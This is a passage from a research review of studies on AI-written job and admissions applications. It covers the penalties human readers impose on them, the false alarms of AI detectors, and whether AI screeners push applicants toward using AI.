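The detection method compares how often words appear in AI and human writing. Suppose a word appears 2 times per 1,000 words in AI text and 0.2 times in human text. If a paper uses it 1.1 times per 1,000 words, the best guess from that word alone is that AI wrote half the paper (0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 1.1). The method combines the evidence from every word in the vocabulary. Sharma and colleagues counted a paper as AI-assisted if the estimated AI share was above 15%.

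Some of the one-point gap probably reflects weaker papers rather than a penalty for AI writing. Sharma and colleagues used one human review to sort papers into weak and strong, then compared the scores from the other reviews. A single low score can be bad luck, but AI-assisted papers were weaker on average, so their low scores were more often deserved. Other reviewers would tend to score those papers low too, even if they didn't notice the AI text. The strong group included only 29 AI-assisted papers, too few to rule out a modest penalty.

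Human readers don't always object to AI text. Leysen and colleagues summarise studies in which people had less trust in others who disclosed using AI, and discounted AI-generated writing more than AI-edited writing. But in a study by Akpinar and colleagues, machine-learning experts who knew how each abstract was written chose the AI-edited version most often.

### Essays for a master's programme

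Better evidence of a penalty comes from university admissions. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) analyses 7,462 applications to an American master's programme in public policy from 2020 to 2025. Each application contained about five essays of 250 to 500 words, along with transcripts, reference letters and usually test scores. Applicants had to sign a statement that they had received no prohibited help, and from 2023 the statement explicitly ruled out generative AI.

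The researchers ran the essays through GPTZero, a commercial detector, and counted only those it labelled "AI written" with high confidence. In 2025, 56% of applicants submitted at least one such essay, up from 22% in 2023. The figure was 69% for international applicants and 39% for domestic ones. GPTZero flagged 0.5% to 1.4% of applicants in the three years before they could have used ChatGPT, so false alarms explain very little of the increase.

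To measure quality, the researchers had a language model score every essay on seven qualities, including grammar, clarity, originality and commitment to public service. They weighted these scores to match five admissions officers' ratings of a sample of essays, and the weighted score correlated at 0.70 with the officers' ratings. Essay quality rose sharply after ChatGPT arrived. Most of the gain was in grammar, style and clarity, and by 2025 it was about twice as large for international applicants as for domestic ones. Some improvements in content began before ChatGPT, so AI may not have caused them. The model may also have overrated AI prose, although this is less likely for grammar, where it counted errors.

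### Did AI use lower the chance of admission?

In 2023 and 2024, each AI-written essay went with a 7.7-point lower chance of admission. Most of that gap reflects other differences between applicants. Isley and colleagues adjusted for about 400 characteristics, such as grades, work experience and the strength of reference letters, using a method called double machine learning. One model predicts an applicant's chance of admission from these characteristics, and another predicts how many AI-written essays such an applicant would submit. The method then compares what the two models failed to predict:

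admission − predicted admission = θ × (AI essays − predicted AI essays) + error

Here admission is 1 if the applicant was admitted and 0 otherwise, and θ is the estimated effect of one more AI-written essay. θ was −1.5 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 1.2. AI users submitted 2.3 such essays on average, so their chance of admission was about 3.5 points lower than similar applicants'.

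This is a net effect, because better writing should have helped AI users. When the researchers also adjusted for essay quality, the penalty rose to 2.6 points per essay, or about 6 points for a typical user. This suggests that readers rewarded the better writing but penalised something else about the essays. The adjusted estimate is less certain because AI use itself changes essay quality, so adjusting for quality can distort the result. The penalty would also look too large if the scorer overrated AI prose.

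The study is observational, since nobody assigned applicants to use AI. Its main strength is that the researchers had the same files as the admissions officers, who knew nothing else about the applicants. Any other difference between applicants that influenced the officers must therefore have been in those files. But 400 measures can still miss things a reader would notice, such as a dull argument or a vague reason for choosing this programme. If people who use AI also tend to have vaguer reasons, they would have lost some of the 3.5 points without AI too.

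Pangram, another detector, gave a similar result. For 2023 alone, the estimate with GPTZero was negative but not statistically significant. The researchers excluded decisions from the 2025 admissions cycle because the programme had changed its process after seeing their findings.

The programme didn't use detection software, so any penalty for AI writing had to come from readers who suspected it. To test whether the five officers could recognise AI writing, the researchers gave each of them up to 100 essays, half of them AI-written, from applicants with similar profiles. The officers rated each essay's quality and how likely it was to be AI-written. Given one AI-written and one human-written essay, an officer would rate the AI-written one as more likely to be AI about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

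Officers also gave lower marks to essays they suspected were AI-written. Each step up the six-point suspicion scale went with a quality rating about 0.12 points lower, also on a six-point scale, after adjusting for automated quality scores. Whether GPTZero had classed the essay as AI-written made no significant further difference. Suspicion may have lowered the ratings, or officers may have suspected AI because they disliked the essay. Randomly telling officers that an essay was AI-written would be a stronger test. Still, the two results together make a causal penalty plausible, although its size is uncertain.

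### Tailored bids on Freelancer.com

Readers can also stop rewarding good writing even if they don't object to AI. On Freelancer.com, workers apply for jobs by submitting a price and a short written proposal, and employers can't see whether a worker used the site's AI writing tool. Galdin and Silbert studied 2.7 million applications for about 61,000 small coding jobs posted between January 2021 and July 2024.

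To measure how well each proposal was tailored to its job, a language model scored it from 0 to 2 on nine criteria. Five concerned tailoring, such as whether the worker had read the post and understood the task. The other four covered grammar, tone, skills and experience. The tailoring criteria counted double, but were scored zero if the worker had copied the proposal almost word for word from another application. The total could range from 0 to 18. In a small sample, the model's scores matched those of human readers about as closely as the readers' scores matched each other.

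Before ChatGPT, a proposal that scored one standard deviation higher on tailoring improved a worker's chances as much as cutting the price by $25.67. From late March 2024, it helped as much as a $14.85 cut. Between the two periods, the average tailoring score rose from 5.2 to 7.5. Proposals written with the platform's own AI tool, introduced in April 2023, averaged 11.9.

Employers had a reason to care less about tailoring. Before ChatGPT, workers who spent longer on a proposal tailored it better and were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. The average time from opening the post to applying was only a minute and a half. With the AI tool, proposals that took longer scored lower for tailoring, and high scores no longer predicted good work. Time spent still did, but employers couldn't see it.

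As in the adoption game, each worker still had a reason to use AI. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) studied a cover-letter tool on the same platform and found that access to it increased callbacks. But after the tool arrived, the correlation between callbacks and how closely a letter matched the job post fell by 51%.

The change may extend beyond proposals. In *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, Siddiq and Zhang (2026) studied contracts on Upwork, a similar platform. In the kinds of work most exposed to AI, the skills and experience in workers' profiles became less important for predicting demand after ChatGPT's release, and price became more important.

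### The simulated loss to able workers

The figures above come from real applications, but Galdin and Silbert's estimate that able workers are hired 19% less often comes from a simulation. They built a model of the market and fitted it only to data from before ChatGPT. The platform doesn't record ability, so they infer it from workers' prices and the time spent on proposals, assuming that more able workers find it easier to write good ones.

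The simulation then removes all of the proposals' value as a signal. Workers compete on price, and the only other information employers have is details such as reputation and country. Compared with the market before ChatGPT, employers hire workers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. The average winning price falls by 5%. Employers are about as well off as before because the lower prices make up for the weaker workers, but workers' total gains from the market fall by 4%.

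The loss is so large partly because more able workers tended to have higher costs, which made it harder for them to win on price. For workers in the top fifth for both ability and cost, the chance of being hired fell by 24%. If the most able workers had been the cheapest, price competition would have favoured them and the loss could have been much smaller.

The 19% figure applies to an extreme case, because tailored proposals on the real platform kept more than half their value to employers. Pagan and colleagues cite it as if it were an observed effect of AI use. Cui and colleagues found no evidence that the cover-letter tool changed overall hiring rates or wages on the platform. This is some evidence against a large fall in wages, but it can't show whether employers were hiring weaker workers.

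### When writing help increased hiring

Applicants did better in an experiment with an earlier kind of writing tool. Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton (2025), in *Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers’ Resumes Increases Hires*, randomly gave half of nearly 500,000 new jobseekers on an online labour market access to the tool. It pointed out errors and awkward phrases in their profiles and suggested corrections, but didn't generate text. Employers hired people with access to the tool 8% more often, at 10% higher wages.

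An earlier draft of the paper, by van Inwegen, Munyikwa and Horton (2023), gives more detail. The jobseekers joined in June and July 2021, before ChatGPT was released, and most came from countries where English isn't the main language. The tool reduced spelling mistakes mainly among the weaker spellers. About 3.1% of jobseekers without the tool found work in their first month, compared with 3.3% of those with it. Employers later gave both groups an average rating of 8.8 out of ten.

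The draft uses these ratings to test two explanations for why employers prefer well-written profiles. One is that good writing signals ability, in which case the tool should have led employers to hire weaker workers and be less satisfied with them. The other is that good writing simply makes a profile easier to understand, in which case employers should be just as satisfied, and they were. A small decline in quality might not have shown up in the ratings, since only a small share of those hired owed their job to the tool.

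The jobseekers' tool fixed mistakes in what they had already written, so they still had to supply the content. The AI tool on Freelancer.com could write a whole proposal from the job post and the worker's profile, so tailoring a proposal no longer took the effort that had made it informative. Admissions officers may want the essay to show how well an applicant writes or thinks, and this programme also banned help from AI.

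The 8% is what a jobseeker gains when many rivals lack the correction tool, and it could shrink if all of them had it. Half of the new jobseekers in the experiment had the tool, but they competed with established workers, and employers had little reason to change how they read profiles. Employers do have a reason once everyone can produce a polished proposal. The experiment also didn't measure whether the newly hired workers took jobs from others.

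*Labor market signals* (2026) reports that AI improved cover letters, especially those of weaker applicants, but didn't lead to more interview invitations. The improvements were mostly in standard parts of the letter that had less influence on recruiters. According to the trial's registration, *Cover Letter Evaluations and LLMs*, the recruiters who judged the letters' quality didn't know which applicants had been able to use AI. When recruiters learned about AI use, they placed more value on good letters written by people.

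### An AI screen followed by a human reader

An applicant whose writing must pass an AI screener before a person reads it may need to satisfy opposite preferences. In the peer-review simulation by Li and colleagues, for example, human judges leaned towards the human-written paper in the pairs where AI reviewers had most favoured the AI-written one.

Suppose a university adds an AI screener that makes AI users 40% more likely to pass, and its human readers then lower their chance of admission by 3.5 percentage points, as in the admissions study. If the readers admit 20% of similar applicants who didn't use AI, they would admit 16.5% of AI users, a relative drop of about 17%. AI users would still be 16% more likely to get in overall (1.4 × 0.825 ≈ 1.16). If the readers admit only 10% of those who didn't use AI, the same 3.5 points is a relative drop of 35%, and AI users would be 9% less likely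 to get in overall (1.4 × 0.65 = 0.91). AI users break even when the readers admit about 12% of similar applicants who didn't use AI.

If each application instead went to only one reader, the threshold from the adoption game would apply. With a gain of 4 points from an AI reader, a loss of 3.5 from a human reader and free AI writing tools, applicants would benefit on average from using the tools once AI read more than 47% of applications (3.5 / 7.5).

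The screener's preference may also be much weaker than 40%, especially if it reads the whole application, as the cover-letter study suggests. If a screener made AI users only 5% more likely to pass, a 5% penalty from human readers would cancel the advantage.

Some applicants can satisfy both AI and human readers, for example by using AI to correct grammar or improve clarity while keeping their own details and voice. Cui and colleagues found that workers who spent more time editing AI drafts were more likely to be hired, though they may also have been keener or more capable. Editing well takes time and the ability to recognize what sounds like AI. Applicants who write in a second language gain the most from better grammar, but may find it hardest to remove the signs that AI helped. Those who can pay a skilled human editor may avoid the problem.

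### When readers and detectors suspect human writers

People who don't use AI can still be marked down if their writing looks like AI. The reported accuracy rates imply that officers in the admissions experiment leaned towards "AI" for about a third of the human-written essays. Half of the essays in that test were AI-written, whereas GPTZero flagged 29% of essays in the real 2025 pool. If officers were equally accurate there, slightly more than half of the essays they suspected would be human-written. Some of the essays counted as human-written could be AI essays that GPTZero missed, but the risk to honest applicants is still considerable.

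Detectors can do much better, depending on which of their labels an institution acts on. GPTZero and Pangram both also have a "mixed" label for text that they judge to be partly AI-written. The table shows the share of applicants in the admissions study who had at least one flagged essay:

| Year | GPTZero: AI, high confidence | GPTZero: AI or mixed, any confidence | Pangram: AI | Pangram: AI or mixed |
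|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 0.7% | 6.4% | 0.2% | 6.3% |
| 2021 | 0.5% | 4.7% | 0.4% | 7.2% |
| 2022 | 1.4% | 6.8% | 0.5% | 11.9% |
| 2023 | 21.8% | 43.2% | 17.4% | 47.1% |
| 2024 | 45.1% | 65.9% | 35.3% | 64.7% |
| 2025 | 56.1% | 75.6% | 45.9% | 63.0% |

The 2022 deadline was the day after ChatGPT's release, so almost every flag in the first three rows is presumably a false alarm. A university that acted on Pangram's "mixed" label would have wrongly suspected about 119 of every 1,000 applicants in 2022, compared with five if it had acted only on the "AI" label. Asking for several essays also increases the risk of wrongly flagging an applicant. With GPTZero's strictest setting, the error rate in 2022 was 0.3% per essay but 1.4% per applicant.

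The share of false accusations also depends on how many people use AI. Suppose a detector catches 90% of AI users and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. If 560 of 1,000 applicants use AI, it flags 504 of them and about four honest applicants. If only 50 use AI, it flags 45 of them and nine or ten honest applicants, so about one accusation in six is wrong. A ban that discouraged AI use would therefore make each accusation less reliable.

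Earlier, Liang and colleagues found that detectors were biased against non-native English speakers. Isley and colleagues found no sign that GPTZero wrongly flagged international applicants more often than domestic ones. But the way an admissions office prepares a file can affect how a detector labels it. When the researchers removed formatting marks, headers and copied essay questions before running the detectors, the labels changed for 1,015 essays, and 865 of these went from AI to not AI.

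## Do people change what they submit because AI will judge it?

Applicants can lose interviews because an evaluator prefers AI writing, whether or not they know about the preference. But it can only change how they write if they know or suspect that an AI will read their application and have some idea of what it rewards. *AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) reports twelve studies, with 13,342 participants in total, on whether people present themselves differently when they know an AI will assess them. In most of the studies, the researchers told some participants that an AI would assess them and others that a person would. Those who expected an AI described themselves as more analytical.

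The table shows the average self-ratings in four of the studies, where 7 is the most analytical (one scale is reversed to match the others):

| Participants | Expecting an AI | Expecting a person | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 278 freelancers applying for a job on Upwork | 4.41 | 4.02 | 0.25 |
| 513 people imagining a college application | 6.00 | 5.59 | 0.44 |
| 1,166 US adults imagining a job application | 5.46 | 5.00 | 0.30 |
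| 1,138 people in a two-stage survey | 5.85 | 5.60 | 0.26 |

An effect size of 0.30 means the averages differ by 0.30 standard deviations, so a typical person expecting an AI describes themselves as more analytical than about 62% of those expecting a human do. The freelancers were real applicants, but the researchers invited them in alternating batches rather than at random, and the margin of error runs from almost zero to about twice the estimate.

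People can rate themselves highly on every attribute, so another study had them rank attributes instead. To qualify for a pool of research participants, 1,789 people ranked four analytical and four intuitive attributes by how well each described them. The ranks of the four analytical attributes add up to 10 if they take the top four places and 18 if the two kinds are evenly mixed. The median total was 16 for people who expected an algorithm to assess them and 18 for those who expected a person. Three more studies with the same task found differences of one or two points. In one of them, some people learned that an AI would assess them first and a human would make the final decision, as many employers promise. Their median was halfway between those of the other two groups.

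Goergen and colleagues also estimated how this could affect selection. In the two-stage survey, people rated themselves twice, at least four days apart, and some had a different assessor the second time. If an employer selected everyone with a rating above 6, 27% of participants would be selected only when an AI assessed them. The researchers chose that threshold, but other thresholds gave similar results. The net change is probably smaller than 27%, because people don't answer identically twice and some would be selected only with a human assessor. If the employer had a fixed number of places, the same people would get them unless some applicants adjusted their answers more than others.

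The shift seems to come from a belief that AI rewards analysis over intuition. When the researchers asked people to write down why an algorithm might be able to focus on emotions and intuition, the shift disappeared and even reversed slightly. More than four times as many people dropped out of that group as out of the others, which makes the comparison less reliable. Still, people seem to respond to what they think an evaluator rewards, whether or not they are right. An accountant might therefore use AI because of a rumour about screening software, or write without it because nobody has told them that the software favours AI-written text.

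Outside the experiments, the effect of expecting AI assessment looks weaker. Goergen and colleagues surveyed 1,421 job applicants who had taken a game-based test without being told who would assess it. Most suspected an algorithm. Those with stronger suspicions reported adjusting their behaviour more, but the correlation was only 0.12.

### Using AI for an AI judge

Goergen and colleagues measured self-presentation, not AI use. Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026) come closer to testing forced adoption in *When an AI Judges Your Work*. In November 2024 they paid 208 people to write captions for 20 photographs, with a $1 bonus for each caption in the top 30% for its image. They randomly assigned each person either ChatGPT or a human as a judge and told them which. People judged by ChatGPT pasted text into 20.1% of their captions, compared with 10.4% for people judged by a human.

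Pasting is only an indirect sign of AI use, but the researchers also offered people $1 for correctly predicting whether a detector would flag their captions, and the answers supported the same conclusion. The result is less certain than the total of 4,160 captions suggests, because 26 people who pasted text into at least 18 of their 20 captions account for about three quarters of the pasting. If a few more of them ended up in one group by chance, that could explain much of the difference.

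The experiment also can't show that people expected ChatGPT to prefer AI text, because they may have expected a human to disapprove of it. In the earlier example, using AI gained an applicant 3 percentage points with an AI reader and lost 2 with a human reader, so two fifths of the 5-point difference came from avoiding the human reader's penalty. If AI readers gave AI text no advantage but human readers still penalized it, people would still use AI more for an AI reader, but they wouldn't be forced to, because they would lose nothing by writing without it.

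The human graders gave higher marks to captions with pasted text. Among captions of the same length, both ChatGPT and the human graders gave lower marks to those written for ChatGPT. People may put less care into work that only a machine will read, which would hurt employers even if no one used AI to do the work.

### How many applicants write with AI

NACE, an American association of university careers staff and employers, found that 46% of graduating students used AI in their job search in 2026, up from 33% a year earlier. It surveyed more than 1,860 graduating students from March to May.

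The share of job seekers who write applications with AI is probably lower than the share who use it anywhere in their search. AZ Big Media reported that 68% of graduates polled by the job site Monster had used AI in their search, but only 35% had used it for résumés or cover letters.

Job boards ask more directly about applications, but they poll their own users. APA-OTS's *Bewerbungsunterlagen* (2026) reports that 50% of 1,005 users of the Austrian job board karriere.at had used AI to prepare application documents, up from 27% two years earlier. CharityJob's *AI in Job Applications 2026* (2026) reports that 64% of 3,207 candidates on a British charity job board had used AI for an application, up from just under half.

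Companies that sell recruiting software tend to publish higher figures. Symplicity's *The AI-Assisted Applicant* (2026) reports that 74% of students use AI, based on a survey from the same spring as NACE's. Hirevue's *2026 Global AI in Hiring Report* (2026) states that 71% of candidates use AI for résumés, but it describes a survey of hiring managers, who may not know whether candidates used it. Salivio's *UK jobseekers use AI in applications, but trust humans* (2026) reports a lower figure from the recruitment firm Omni RMS, which found that 47% of 739 British candidates used AI.

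### How many employers screen with it

Independent surveys suggest that fewer employers than applicants use AI. SHRM, the American association for human resources staff, surveyed more than 1,700 of them in December 2025, and 27% said their organisations used AI in recruiting. That includes writing job adverts and scheduling interviews, so the share that screened applications with AI is at most 27% and probably lower. Among organisations with at least 5,000 employees, 60% used AI somewhere in human resources, compared with 33% of those with fewer than 100.

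European figures are lower still. The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies* reports that in 2025, 20% of EU businesses with ten or more employees used AI, and 11.8% used it to analyse written language. Businesses that screen résumés with a language model belong in the second group, though some may not realise that their recruiting software contains one.

Polls by companies that sell résumé-writing tools give a different impression. *73% of Employers Say They Use AI in Hiring Decisions* (O'Bannon, 2026) reports on a survey by MyPerfectResume, and *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI* (Bramwell) reports on one by Resume Genius. These companies benefit if jobseekers believe software will judge them. But in the Resume Genius poll, only 35% of hiring managers said their company used AI to screen or rank applications, which is much closer to SHRM's figure. Much of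 the disagreement comes from counting any use of AI in hiring as screening.

These surveys count employers, but the incentive to use AI depends on m, the share of applications that AI reads. Large employers receive more applications and use AI more often. If the 27% of employers in SHRM's survey received half of all applications and screened every one with AI, m would be 50%.

Most automated screening may not involve a language model. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026) cites a 2021 survey by Fuller and colleagues, published before ChatGPT existed. More than 90% of executives whose companies had recruitment software used it to filter or rank applicants, and 88% agreed that it rejected qualified people whose résumés didn't match the job description exactly. A filter that searches for "accounts payable" doesn't favor AI prose, and an applicant can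 pass it by copying the phrase from the advert.

### Why growing use doesn't show forced adoption

Suppose 50 of the 100 accountants use AI. If 45 of them would still use it with a human reader, only five use it because an AI will evaluate what they submit. Surveys of AI use measure how many people use it, but not how many would still use it with a human reader.

People have other reasons to use AI. Someone who sends 50 applications and saves 20 minutes on each gains almost 17 hours, even if no reader cares about the prose. Someone writing in a second language may want to avoid mistakes that would put off a recruiter. Better writing can also help with human readers, as the correction tool did for jobseekers. AI writing has spread even where people make the decisions, as with the admissions essays and the proposals on Freelancer.com.

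Applicants may also be responding to screening that doesn't exist. In CharityJob's *AI in Recruitment* (2026), 64% of candidates on the British charity job board had used AI for an application, but only 30% of 145 recruiters had ever used it in recruitment for any purpose. The experiments by Goergen and colleagues suggest that a mistaken belief can be enough to change behaviour.

In interviews for *AI-Mediated Hiring and the Job Search of Blind and Low-Vision Individuals* (2026), some jobseekers described using AI specifically to get past automated screening. One asked ChatGPT which keywords an employer would look for, and another was "pretty sure" that employers used AI to save labour. This is direct evidence of the motive, but it comes from a small group, and they mostly thought about keywords, a strategy that would work equally well against older keyword filters.

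Larger surveys give less direct evidence about motives. In the CharityJob survey, 41% of candidates agreed that AI improved their chances, but the question didn't distinguish between human and AI readers. *Artificial Intelligence and the Candidate Experience* (Gray, 2025) reports that 56% of surveyed students thought it fair to use tools like ChatGPT if employers screen with AI. That may be a justification for using AI rather than a reason they use it, since people can think something is fair without doing it.

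### Evidence that would isolate the pressure

An employer could test this more directly by randomly assigning each applicant an AI or a human as first reader, telling them which before they write, and comparing AI use between the two groups. If the employer could measure AI use accurately, about 1,600 applicants per group would usually be enough to detect a rise from 50% to 55%. To separate the AI's preference for AI prose from the human penalty on it, the employer could tell a third group that an AI will score only their qualifications and ignore the prose. If this group used AI less than the original AI-reader group, the difference would come from the reward people in the original group expected for AI prose.

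Researchers could also compare employers that switch to AI screening at different dates:

effect = change in AI use at employers that switched − change at employers that had not

If the share of applications written with AI rose from 40% to 55% at employers that switched to AI screening, and from 40% to 52% at employers that didn't, the switch would account for three percentage points of the increase. This assumes that applicants knew about the switch and that the two groups of employers were otherwise similar. The second assumption is doubtful. In *Resume-ing Control* (2026), recruiters described a cycle in which more AI-written applications made them feel they needed AI to filter them. An employer might therefore switch because its applicants already use AI, and the screening would then look like the cause.

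No study of job applications appears to have used either method. The caption experiment is the closest substitute, but its bonuses were small, and it didn't separate the expectation that AI text would be rewarded from relief that no human would read it. We therefore don't know whether AI evaluators are already forcing applicants to adopt AI. The economics gives good reason to expect some effect where applicants believe AI screens them, but we can't tell from the adoption figures how large it is.

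Any such test would also have to count people who withdraw. *Better Together* (2025) describes an experiment by Hardy and colleagues with about 3,000 applicants for American technology jobs. Requiring a recorded interview that an AI would evaluate reduced the number who continued by about 53%, and the drop was largest among women and the most qualified applicants. The recorded format may have put people off as much as the AI did. But if a notice about AI screening had a similar effect, AI use among the remaining applicants could rise without anyone changing how they write.

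### Who goes without AI

Only about half of American adults use chatbots, according to Pew Research Center (2026). Cost probably keeps few of the others away, because hosted chatbots have free versions, although people limited to small models on their own computers would be at a disadvantage. A lack of skill or a dislike of AI seems more important. NACE's *Student Concerns About AI Tempering Their Use of It in Job Search* reports that, among graduating students who didn't use AI in 2025, the most common reason was ethical concerns (28.9%), followed by a lack of expertise (24.6%), and that 15.9% feared an employer would notice.

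Cheaper AI would do little for people who object to using it. In the CharityJob survey, more than half of those who hadn't used AI or weren't sure said they were unlikely to use it in future. More than a third of all candidates said they checked an employer's AI policy and followed it. If an employer bans AI but its evaluator favours AI writing, candidates who follow the ban lose out to those who ignore it.

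Training could help those who lack skill, but universities don't seem to provide much of it. Only 13% of graduating students in 2026 said their classes were preparing them to use AI, and NACE's *What You Need to Know* notes significant gaps by gender and race. People writing in a second language can also find it harder to notice when a rewrite has changed their meaning.

An employer can easily mistake skill with AI for skill at the job. *Screening AI-equipped applicants* (2026) models this problem with applicants who differ both in how productive they would be and in how well they can polish an application. An accountant who rarely uses chatbots may know the tax rules well and still submit the weaker résumé. If the job involves working with AI, though, the employer may learn something useful from the difference.
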